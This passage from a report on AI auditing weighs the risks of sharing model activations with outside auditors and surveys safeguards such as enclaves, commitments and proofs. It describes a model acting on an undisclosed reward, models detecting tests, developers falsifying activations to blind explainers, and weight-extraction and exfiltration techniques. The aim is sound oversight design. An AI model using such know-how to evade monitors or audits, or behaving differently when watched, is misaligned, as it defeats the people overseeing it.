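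To show that the suspicion itself restrains the model, the auditor would have to change the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a toy experiment. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edit into a direction and added it to the activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the model was not simply repeating a word from it. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

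To do the same, an auditor would need a reconstructor that produces vectors in the target's coordinates. If a developer won't let outsiders edit activations, it could make an agreed edit itself and return the outputs, but the auditor would then have to trust that the developer made the edit correctly.

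## What could leak if a developer hands over activations?

Activations could reveal the text the model was processing, details of its design, and a small part of its weights, and they could help someone train an imitation. The text is probably the easiest to extract. Activations don't let someone run the model without monitoring or train away its refusals, as a copy of the weights would.

### How well developers protect weights

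A developer's security is usually rated on a five-level scale, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A developer at the first level can keep out amateurs, and one at the third can resist cybercrime syndicates and insiders, as a speaker explains in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says the fifth level could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. The FAR.AI speaker guesses that most leading companies are between the second and third levels.

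The companies' public statements fit that guess. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it protects its most capable models' weights against most non-state attackers, including corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack. States were still out of scope in its next report, in August, and Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet keep them out, according to a security blog's reading of that report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly RAND's fourth level for the whole industry once AI can replace large teams of top researchers, but the company does not commit to meeting it on its own. For misuse risks, Google has adopted "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according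 to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI announced stronger weight protection and encryption for its Astra model in August 2026, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

A capable state might steal the weights outright and have little use for activations. Activations would be more useful to someone who can't get past the developer's defences but could get past the auditor's. Once the data leaves the developer, it is only as safe as the auditor's computers, and a small testing firm or university group is unlikely to match a frontier developer's security. Anthropic has already had a security breach involving outside partners. ai.rud.is reports that in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that gave them access to models including Claude Mythos Preview,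 which remained reachable for about two weeks. They did not get any weights.

### The last layer

In one case, activations do reveal weights exactly. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$z = W h.$$

The model then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. $W$ has one row for each token and one column for each number in $h$.

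Imagine a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and activations of two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ a+b \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who saw only the scores would notice that they vary in two independent ways, and could conclude that the model's activations have two numbers. Llama-3.1-70B produces 128,256 scores, but they vary in at most 8,192 independent ways. If $Z$ contains the scores from $n$ prompts, one column per prompt, and $H$ contains the matching activations, then $Z = WH$. The rank of $Z$, which is the number of independent columns, normally grows with each new prompt until it reaches the length of the activations, $d$, then stops growing. Someone with only the scores can therefore work out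 $d$, the model's width.

They don't fully reveal $W$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W h = (W G)(G^{-1} h),$$

so a model with output matrix $WG$ and suitably altered activations would produce the same scores. Releasing the final activations removes this ambiguity. With $d$ independent activations in $H$ and their scores in $Z$,

$$W = Z H^{-1}.$$

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted this information from commercial models using only their token scores. For less than $20, they recovered the output matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to the unknown $G$, and confirmed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI's interface returned scores for only the most likely tokens, but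 users could raise the scores of tokens they chose, which let the researchers reconstruct the full list. The researchers had OpenAI's approval for the extraction and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still listed such leaks among the risks of showing evaluators token probabilities.

For Llama-3.1-70B, $W$ has $128{,}256 \times 8{,}192$ entries, or about 1.05 billion, which is 1.5% of the model's weights. The share is larger in small models, at about 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody could run the model with $W$ alone, although Carlini and colleagues suggest that it might help with future attacks.

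A developer can prevent this by never releasing final activations together with scores, but the hidden layer nearest the output helped most in Goyal, Cen and Ho's lie-detection experiments. An auditor who wants that layer might have to give up token probabilities. Even then, the auditor could estimate $W$ from the words the model chose, though this would take far more examples and be less exact.

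### Why inner layers are harder

The formula for $W$ works because the recipient sees the input and output of a single multiplication. Each inner layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 218 million weights, spread over several multiplications with nonlinear steps in between. Its attention step also brings in vectors from earlier tokens. Activations from one layer show the result of all the processing up to that point, but not the separate steps that produced it. Carlini and colleagues list attention, normalisation and size among the reasons why methods for exactly extracting small networks don't work on production language models.

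Releasing activations from two neighbouring layers would be riskier, because they show the second layer's inputs and outputs. Each token gives 4,096 equations, so about 53,000 tokens would give as many equations as the layer has unknown weights. Having that many equations doesn't provide a way to solve them, but someone could train a new layer to reproduce the outputs from the inputs, and it might behave much like the original even with different weights. With activations from every layer, they could try this for the whole model.

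Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could let evaluators recover internal parameters, embedding layers or "even weights". The evidence they cite is narrower. According to Carlini and colleagues, the research cited for weights extracted only a private final layer added to a public model. Another cited result is that researchers could copy a two-layer network almost exactly if they could compute its gradients. This suggests a developer should be more cautious about gradients than activations, and negotiate the two separately.

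### Clues to the design

A single activation reveals the model's width, because anyone can count the numbers in it. Width often indicates a model's total size. If the auditor receives one vector per token, along with the text each vector came from, the data also shows how the model divides text into tokens. Labelling a layer "halfway through" would reveal less about the number of layers than labelling it "layer 40 of 80".

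A competitor would probably learn more from the techniques used to build the model than from its dimensions. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) argues that this know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The report identifies 44 ways such insights could leak and proposes a separate scale of five security levels for them.

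An explainer could also leak information by describing what a model learned from a confidential training document. The same description might give the auditor valuable evidence and reveal the developer's trade secret. Limiting the amount of data shared would not help.

### Training an imitation

A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies' models improved. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that copies made this way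 are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

These cases involved text, and each activation holds far more data than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 conveys at most 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. Much of this will be redundant or useless to another model, but a competitor could still try to train on it. Engineers sometimes compress their own models by training a smaller model to match the original's internal vectors as well as its answers, and a competitor could try the same with released activations. It is unclear how much a single layer would help, especially if the two models have different designs.

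How much an imitator could learn probably depends more on the inputs than on the number of vectors. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding, cyber-offence or biology. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used far more texts than that for adapter training, but the target model only processed them as input. Those activations might show an imitator how the target represents an encyclopaedia entry, but they would reveal little about how it debugs a program. Activations from an audit's test runs are likely to be more valuable, because they record the model doing skilled work.

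Activations could also undo an existing defence. Anthropic shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, and for its Fable 5 model it also has a smaller model paraphrase Claude's remarks between tool calls. Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the benefit of this training for coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. The report describes the defences as not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to bypass them. If a developer released activations from the original reasoning, the recipient could try to get around the defences by reconstructing the original words.

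### Recovering private text

That kind of reconstruction doesn't require a large model. Millicent Li and colleagues rebuilt texts from activations using T5-Base, which is far smaller than Llama. When they used only one token's activation per text, an ordinary Llama could answer about 30% of factual questions from the rebuilt texts. With activations from every token, it scored a little more than twice as high.

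An auditor who follows the method in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* begins by training an adapter to recover text from activations, so cross-model explanation makes this risk hard to avoid. The adapter would work on any activations from the same layer of the same model. If activations from customers' conversations leaked later, someone with the adapter could try to recover the conversations' text. The developer should therefore treat the adapter as sensitive too, even though it contains none of the model's weights.

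Activations from test prompts mainly risk exposing the developer's own instructions and the model's hidden reasoning. The risk is greater if the auditor wants to compare tests with real use, as Anthropic's researchers did when they measured how often Opus 4.6 identified a conversation as a possible test. That comparison needs activations from real conversations, which may contain medical questions, business plans or passwords. Removing the text and keeping only the activations would not make these conversations anonymous. A developer should require the same consent and protection for the activations as for the conversations themselves.

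### How much data would leave

The amount of data matters because one defence against theft relies on the weights being large. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes of weights would take a long time and be easier to notice. By August 2026 it had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer with such a block would have to make an exception for an audit that copied activations off its systems.

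The table assumes two bytes per number. Except where it states otherwise, the activations come from a single layer.

| Released data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 512 vectors, enough to carry over a refusal direction | 4 MB | 8 MB |
| 100,000 vectors, as in the imagined coding audit | 0.8 GB | 1.6 GB |
| 1.42 million vectors, an upper bound for adapter training | 11.6 GB | 23.3 GB |
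| 1.42 million vectors from every layer | 372 GB | 1.9 TB |
| The model's weights | 16 GB | 141 GB |

The figure of 1.42 million allows a separate vector for each of the 469,000 samples and 950,000 questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. It is an upper bound because many questions concern the same text and could share a vector. For the smaller model, the activations could take up almost three-quarters as much space as the weights. The proportion falls to about a sixth for the larger model because its weights increase faster than the length of its vectors. For a frontier model with several terabytes of weights, it would probably be a few per cent at most. Releasing activations from every layer, however, would take many times as much space as the weights of either Llama model.

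Suppose a model's weights take up 2 TB and a thief can send out 1 GB a day without anyone noticing. Stealing the weights would take 2,000 days. If the developer raised the limit on outgoing data to 25 GB a day for audits, and the thief could hide the weights in that traffic, it would take 80 days. A single approved transfer is therefore much safer than a permanently higher limit.

Someone would also have to check the contents of the transfer. Activations and weights are both long lists of numbers, so a file of stolen weights could pass for a file of activations. The developer could guard against this by having a second team rerun a random sample of the prompts and compare the results with the file. A written explanation is easier to check because it takes up less than a kilobyte and a person can read it before the developer sends it.

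### What each safeguard would cost the audit

Releasing activations from only one layer is the most clearly worthwhile restriction. It withholds the examples that would help someone imitate the layers in between, and if the layer isn't the last one, it also protects the output matrix. The auditor may choose the wrong layer, but several could be tested on the developer's premises before activations from one are released.

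Tlaie and Farrell (2025) warn in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that someone could reverse-engineer sensitive parts of a model during a remote evaluation by querying it repeatedly, if the interface returns detailed answers without limits. For activations, a limit should count vectors instead of prompts. The two hundred prompts in the imagined coding audit would yield over twelve times the 8,192 vectors needed to solve for the output matrix of Llama-3.1-70B. A limit low enough to prevent that calculation would also make it impossible to train an adapter by the published recipe.

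Adding random noise to the vectors has a measurable cost. Suppose a probe's scores for honest and deceptive replies form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 2 apart. The probe's AUROC is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+1}}\right) \approx 0.92,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If the noise adds a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, the variance of each curve doubles, and the AUROC falls to

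$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2+2}}\right) \approx 0.84.$$

The auditor could still average over many replies to estimate how often the model lies, but would be less sure whether any one reply was a lie. If the developer added fresh noise each time, a thief could repeat a prompt 100 times and average the results to cut the noise to a tenth, so the developer would need to return the same noisy vector for the same prompt. Tlaie and Farrell propose adding noise to the results of an evaluation, such as its performance figures. This would interfere less with the auditor's work, but it would not protect activations the developer had already handed over.

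Compressing the vectors may be a better compromise. In one comparison in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, adapters that compressed each activation to 1,024 numbers scored 0.345 on BERTScore, against 0.353 without compression, while word overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.296 to 0.258. A developer that did the compression itself could release a quarter as much data from Llama-3.1-8B and hide the model's width. But the compression was trained and tested on the same kinds of question, so it could easily discard a faint sign of something the auditor had not thought to ask about.

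The developer could also multiply every vector by the same secret rotation matrix before release. This should hardly hinder the auditor as long as the rotation never changes, because an explainer built from a different model has to learn unfamiliar coordinates anyway. The rotation would stop the recipient from recovering the output matrix in its original coordinates, but it would not protect the text or prevent imitation, because it preserves all the information in the vectors.

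The simplest way to protect users is to use invented or public text as input. This works well for training an adapter, which requires widely varied text but not private text. It is less suitable for the audit, because the model may behave differently on artificial prompts that resemble a test. For the audit, the developer could ask some users for permission to include their conversations, or let the auditor examine real traffic without taking a copy.

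These technical limits can't stop an auditor from misusing or losing what they receive. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened which files. Tlaie and Farrell add that contracts should set out penalties for disclosure without weakening protection for whistleblowers. Other industries already use such measures, and they reduce the audit's accuracy only slightly. They work better against carelessness than against a determined thief, and the developer can't take back data that has already leaked.

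The most protective option is to release only the explainer's text. Two hundred explanations would fit in a fraction of a megabyte, and nobody could use them to solve for a weight matrix. The text could still repeat a system prompt or a customer's name, so the developer would want to review it first and perhaps redact some of it. The auditor might also lose the ability to run a second explainer on the same vectors or swap in activations from another input, depending on where the explainer runs and who controls it.

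## Where could the explainer run, and what would each side have to trust?

A developer that releases only an explainer's text reveals much less than one that releases activations. But somebody then has to run the explainer alongside the developer's model, and the auditor may not trust whoever does. The table compares five possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | What leaves the developer | What the auditor reveals | Possible explainer | Who could cheat |
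|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sends activations to the auditor's site | Activations, both for training an adapter and for the audit | The prompts | One built from a different model | The developer, by sending false activations; the auditor, by misusing real ones |
| The auditor installs an explainer at the developer's site | Text | The prompts, the questions and the explainer | One built from a different model | The developer, by falsifying activations or text; the auditor, by hiding data in the text |
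| The auditor queries a copy of the target that the developer has turned into an explainer | Text | The prompts and the questions | A copy of the target | The developer, at every step |
| Both models run in a secure enclave or at a neutral site | Agreed results, and the weights (encrypted, if an enclave is used) when the site is not the developer's | Little beyond the results, if the enclave is secure | Either kind | The developer, by loading another model; anyone who can break the enclave or who controls the site |
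| Auditors work on the developer's premises | Findings, and whatever the auditors remember | Usually the prompts and the questions | Either kind | The developer, through its control of the machines; the auditors, by taking secrets with them |

Sending activations out gives the auditor the most freedom. The auditor can choose the explainer, ask it questions the developer never sees, and repeat the analysis months later with a second explainer. This arrangement also exposes the developer to most of the leaks that activations make possible.

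Installing the auditor's explainer at the developer's site avoids the largest release, because the adapter can train there too. The developer might still worry that the explainer secretly encodes activations in its descriptions. At 50 tokens each, descriptions of the 100,000 vectors in the imagined coding audit could carry at most about 10 MB, compared with 0.8 GB for the activations. Descriptions that still read normally would carry far less. The auditor has more to fear, because a developer that holds the explainer can study its weaknesses, or train the model until the explainer stops reporting anything alarming.

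A developer that already has a copy-based explainer, as Anthropic does, could let auditors query it at little extra cost. The auditor would get the kind of explainer that has usually been the most accurate, but the developer would control the target, the explainer and the text the auditor receives.

Tlaie and Farrell, writing in March 2025, preferred evaluations on the developer's premises but called them "currently unfeasible". They meant inspections across borders, which governments might resist for fear of espionage and which no international body has the authority to order. They thought voluntary visits were possible in the meantime, and evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement. An auditor from a country that the developer's government distrusts would still have trouble getting in. An auditor on site also needs many of the same checks as one outside, because being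 in the building doesn't show what a machine is running.

### False activations and blind explainers

A developer with something to hide could run a version of the model with extra safety training, or send activations from a different prompt. It could also run the right model on the right prompt and then edit the recorded activations. If the developer knew which direction represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested, it could subtract that direction from every vector before handing over the file. The model's answers would still be genuine, so testing them could not reveal the edit.

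Even cruder substitutions are hard to detect from outside. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that secretly answer customers with a cheaper model. They used benchmark scores, token probabilities and statistical tests on the outputs to try to catch providers that compressed the model, swapped it for only some requests, or evaded the benchmarks. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites their work as showing that tests comparing the overall distribution of answers fail when a provider substitutes 20% of responses or fewer. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, detects lower rates of substitution by looking for individual responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce, even with different settings.

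An auditor could use tests like these to check that the model in the audit is the one customers get. The tests can't check the activations, because a developer could falsify them and still return genuine answers. The auditor's adapter can partly check them, because it has learned to rebuild text from activations. If the rebuilt text has nothing to do with the prompt, the activations came from somewhere else. But activations from a close relative of the model, or activations with one direction removed, would probably pass.

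If the developer supplies the explainer, the auditor must also trust that it has no important blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that trained explainers can develop blind spots for particular concepts, failing to report them even when the information is present. A developer could supply such an explainer without knowing it. If the explainer reported no deception, the auditor could not tell whether the model was honest or the explainer was blind to deception. As a precaution, the auditor could choose a secret for the developer to train into a version of the target, then check whether the explainer finds it. This would test only the concepts that the auditor thought to plant.

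### The developer's doubts

A developer may also object to the auditor's choice of model. Qwen3-4B, the usual explainer in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, comes from Alibaba, which competes with the American developers an auditor might examine. Running a downloaded copy offline sends nothing to Alibaba. The adapter is more sensitive, because it translates the developer's activations into a form that a rival's model can read. A rival that obtained both the adapter and a collection of activations would have a head start in training on them. The developer could require the auditor to use an offline model and delete the adapter afterwards, but then nobody could repeat the analysis if the result were disputed.

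Disputes are likely, because a report that a model conceals its aims could delay a release. The developer would want to know whether the finding was an artefact of the auditor's tool. To check, it would need the explainer, the adapter, the exact questions and all the answers, including those left out of the report, but the auditor may want to keep some of these secret for the next audit.

A third party could repeat the analysis confidentially. The auditor could also set the questions and the criteria for a positive result beforehand, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that plan. The auditor could later disclose the plan to the developer or a referee, who could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the criteria were not chosen after seeing the results.

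### Keeping the tests secret

If a developer trains a model on an auditor's tests, even by accident through stored logs, the model may behave well on those tests but no better elsewhere. The developer can normally read the test prompts when it runs them on its own systems. The questions put to the explainer are also sensitive, because they reveal what the auditor suspects. Sending activations to an explainer outside the developer's systems keeps those questions private, but the developer still sees the prompts.

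The auditor could hide 200 test prompts among 1,800 ordinary requests. A developer who picked a prompt at random would then find a test one time in ten. But prompts that look staged are easy to pick out, so hiding them this way protects only realistic tests. The auditor could also use each prompt only once, which makes audits more expensive and harder to compare over time. A contract can forbid training on the prompts, but the auditor would struggle to detect a breach.

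Exposed tests also create security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence institute RUSI, rate accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation data and results. They are mainly concerned that attackers could learn a model's known weaknesses. An enclave that hid the prompts from the developer would help with both problems, provided the developer could not later recover them from its logs or from the published results.

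### Commitments and random rechecks

The simplest defence against a swapped model is a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. It is infeasible to find other weights that give the same string, so if the developer publishes it before the audit and later changes models, the strings will not match. Tlaie and Farrell propose such a check before an evaluation starts. One commitment to the weights can serve many audits, but each audit needs new commitments to its activations. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) divides the work in the same way in a system for proving how a developer trained a model.

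A commitment doesn't show that the activations came from the committed weights. Somebody can check this by rerunning a random sample of the prompts. The developer first commits to the activations for every prompt, and only then does the checker choose which prompts to rerun. If a share $\sigma$ of the recordings is false and the checker reruns $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one false recording is about

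$$1 - (1-\sigma)^k.$$

If the developer has falsified 5% of the recordings, rerunning 20 at random gives a 64% chance of catching at least one false recording, and rerunning 59 gives a 95% chance. If half the recordings are false, five reruns give a 97% chance. If only 1% are false, the checker needs 299 reruns for a 95% chance. Random checks therefore work well against widespread fraud but are likely to miss a single false recording, so an auditor whose main finding depends on one transcript should always have that transcript rerun.

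The order of these steps matters. In Song's system, the provider's own software normally derives the sample from the commitment, so a dishonest provider could keep making new commitments until it got a convenient sample. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and wants the chance of success to stay below $2^{-40}$. With half the work false, this requires

$$2^{64} \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^k \le 2^{-40},$$

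or at least 104 samples. Song uses 105 for each of three kinds of check, 315 in all. An auditor who chooses the sample after receiving the commitment removes most of this problem and needs far fewer.

Choosing who does the rerunning is harder, because the checker needs the weights. Song points out that existing recomputation methods require the checker to have the weights, the full context and the random seed, none of which a closed model's customers have. The checker could be a neutral party, a separate machine on the developer's premises that the auditor controls, or a small enclave. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses an enclave to recheck random samples of training work done on ordinary, untrusted chips. Even a slow enclave could be enough for an audit with a few dozen reruns. The checker must allow for small rounding differences between machines, and a developer could hide very small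 edits within that allowance.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a computation without rerunning it. The developer commits to every step, and the checker asks to see random parts. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof by an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. Each part the checker sees includes some of the weights, so repeated audits of a closed model would reveal it piece by piece.

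### What an enclave would prove

An enclave is hardware that stops even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside it. When it starts, the chip signs a measurement of the loaded software with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, would let each side check the software before trusting it with anything.

For an audit, both sides would first inspect and agree on a program. The developer would then encrypt and send its weights, and the auditor would do the same with the prompts, questions and explainer. Each would release its decryption key only after checking the chip's signature. Inside the enclave, the program would compare the weights with the published commitment, run the target, pass its activations to the explainer, and output only the agreed results. This would prevent the developer from editing the activations before they reach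 the explainer, and the auditor from keeping them.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that protects both the model and the audit. The prototype ran a compressed Llama-3 model on ordinary processors rented from Amazon, with high overhead. The researchers estimated that suitable graphics chips could reduce the cost to about five times normal. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep a model private during a remote evaluation, but were unsure whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enclaves as suited to bounded tasks on a single chip.

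Those doubts no longer hold for newer hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of the same models with and without enclave protection on a machine with eight B200 chips. Protection slowed a model of 229 billion weights by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. With poorly configured software, the loss was 30% to 40%, which may explain some of the worse figures reported elsewhere. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They measured only how much the protection slowed the models and assumed that it was secure.

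That security is harder to take for granted in an audit. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), enclave designs have been giving up resistance to physical attack for speed. If the enclave is in the developer's data centre, the auditor has to worry that the developer will physically tamper with it. Moving it to a neutral site protects the auditor better, but then the developer has to send its weights off-site, even if they are encrypted. The two sides might compromise on a machine at the developer's site, with seals and cameras that a third party controls.

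Model size and chip choice also limit what an enclave can do now. Each B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so a machine with eight has 1.46 TB. A frontier model with several terabytes of weights would need more than one machine, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of protecting traffic between machines. Song notes that this kind of attestation is unavailable on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that uses those chips would have to move its model to different hardware for the audit, so the auditor would examine a slightly different system from the one customers use.

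Attestation also requires some trust. It shows which program ran, but a program that both sides approved can still contain a flaw. Everyone has to trust the manufacturer's keys and design. Attestation also doesn't show that customers receive the committed model, unless the public service produces similar evidence or the auditor compares its answers with the enclave's.

### Proofs that do not rely on hardware

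A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that a model with a given commitment produced a given answer, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip. Until recently, such proofs were practical only for small models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. FlashProve works on passages of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one output token per proof.

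Solberg's own system, Sable, proves an entire reply and handles contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, but it does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, and recommends Sable for open models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the amount of proving by committing to every stage of the computation and proving only a few. Its largest test, on Llama-2-70B with an eight-token context, proved five of 163 stages, three of them chosen at random. Three random checks would detect a forgery confined to one stage only about 2% of the time, so an auditor would need to run such checks on many prompts.

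For cross-model explanation, a proof of the final answer isn't enough, because the developer could still edit the activations it sends. The proof has to cover the layer that the auditor reads. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, offers a suitable structure. For each layer $\ell$, the developer proves that

$$h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}; W_\ell),$$

where $f_\ell$ is the layer's computation and $W_\ell$ its committed weights. Each proof also contains a commitment to the activations going in and another to those coming out, and the output commitment of one layer must match the input commitment of the next. All the activations stay hidden in Wang's system. For an audit, the developer could presumably reveal them at one agreed layer, and the auditor could check them against that layer's commitment. So far, however, Wang has measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers, against 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

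| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave (Asad and Grunseid) | 397 billion weights | 1–3% of speed, measured at 229 billion | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| FlashProve, as Song reports | 400.7 billion | 71–93 times the normal time to process the input | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 41–50 times the normal computation | No |
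| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion, with eight tokens | 1,259 seconds to prove five stages, not counting the run itself | Not guaranteed |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | 4 billion, with very few samples | About 103 times normal inference, measured at 0.6 billion | Designed to, but part of the security proof is unfinished |
| NanoZK (Wang) | Single layers, 128 numbers wide | 94 seconds per layer | Yes |

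These proofs are more practical in an audit than in a public service, because an audit might need them for only a few hundred prompts. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. The auditor also has to download the 135 MiB proof and spend 19 seconds checking it.

Accuracy may be the larger obstacle. Most of these systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number calculations, so the proof concerns a slightly different model. In Solberg's test on ordinary text, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Its activations would also differ, so an explainer trained on the original's activations might read them less well. Song's system instead checks the usual arithmetic within a tolerance, but at its default settings it can accept a response even if nearly half of the computation is wrong. Those settings suit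 a customer worried about being served a cheaper model, but they would not protect an auditor from a developer that edited one layer.

For a frontier model, an enclave is therefore the more practical choice today if both sides accept the hardware. Proofs are most useful when they don't. The two can also be combined: the enclave can run most of the computation, with occasional proofs or neutral reruns to check it. Tlaie and Farrell also considered computing directly on encrypted data, but judged this far from ready for modern language models.

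### Proposals for secure outside access

The RUSI report is the broadest attempt to turn such precautions into common practice. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including developers, evaluators and security specialists, partly through three workshops in late 2025. They produced a matrix that rates the risks of different kinds of access to closed models as low, medium or high. Google supported the project.

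Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as a high risk for model theft and accidental exposure. This rating covers both activations and weights, but they explain the theft risk by referring to the weights and architecture, so an auditor asking for only one layer's activations could fairly argue for a lower rating. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. That would make it harder to get permission to edit activations, which is the most convincing test of an explanation.

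The recommended controls include enclaves, environments that block exports, session logs, staff screening and data deletion. Hurel and colleagues also recommend contracts that strictly prohibit "distillation-style" data logging during an evaluation. Collecting activations from hundreds of thousands of texts to train an adapter closely resembles this kind of logging, so either the contract would need an exception or the adapter would have to be trained at the developer's site.

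Past leaks show why developers want such terms. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A contractor for Anthropic left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in refining the company's models. Neither leak involved an audit of activations, but both resulted from how people outside the company handled its material.

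Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for this kind of access. They want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for levels of access, common security practices and a way to share information about incidents. Tlaie and Farrell's more technical proposals would combine enclaves, restricted interfaces, checks on the submitted model and tamper-proof logs with legal safeguards. They cite OpenMined, the National Deep Inference Fabric and NNsight as projects already building tools that let others examine models or data without the owners giving up control. An interface of this kind could return activations or an explainer's text to auditors outside the company.

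### If an enclave can hold a copy, why use a different model?

The main objection to a copy-based explainer is that it contains the developer's weights. An enclave removes that objection because the target and its copy could both run inside it, and neither side could take the copy away. The auditor would also have the more accurate kind of explainer. Its advantage would be greatest on unfamiliar material, where explainers built from other models have done worst. No activations would have to leave the enclave to train an adapter.

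The auditor also wouldn't have to accept the developer's version of the copy, because they could train their own inside the enclave with questions the developer never saw. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% for training on eight protected chips. Memory doesn't have to be a problem, because a LoRA explainer can share the target's weights.

Using a different model as the explainer still has some advantages over using a copy of the target. Its makers can publish it, so other researchers can look for its blind spots before any audit, and several auditors can use it on several developers' models. A copy works for only one target, and outsiders can't inspect it. A copy also starts with the target's habits, so if the target has learned to avoid mentioning something, the copy might avoid it too, though training could remove that habit. An explainer from another model family is less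 likely to share the habit, so it is useful as a second opinion even inside an enclave.

The other argument is that a breached enclave could expose more than a limited release would. An attacker who broke into an enclave at a neutral site could take both the developer's weights and the auditor's tests. If the developer had sent out only activations, the attacker could steal those but not the model. A developer that trusts its own security more than any chip manufacturer's might therefore prefer to send out only activations rather than put its model in an enclave it doesn't control.

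If the auditor has access to an enclave that both sides trust, it should probably use a copy of the audited model as the main explainer and a different model to check it. Without such an enclave, the auditor can hold and independently run only a different model as the explainer, and the developer's main concession is sharing the activations that explainer needs.
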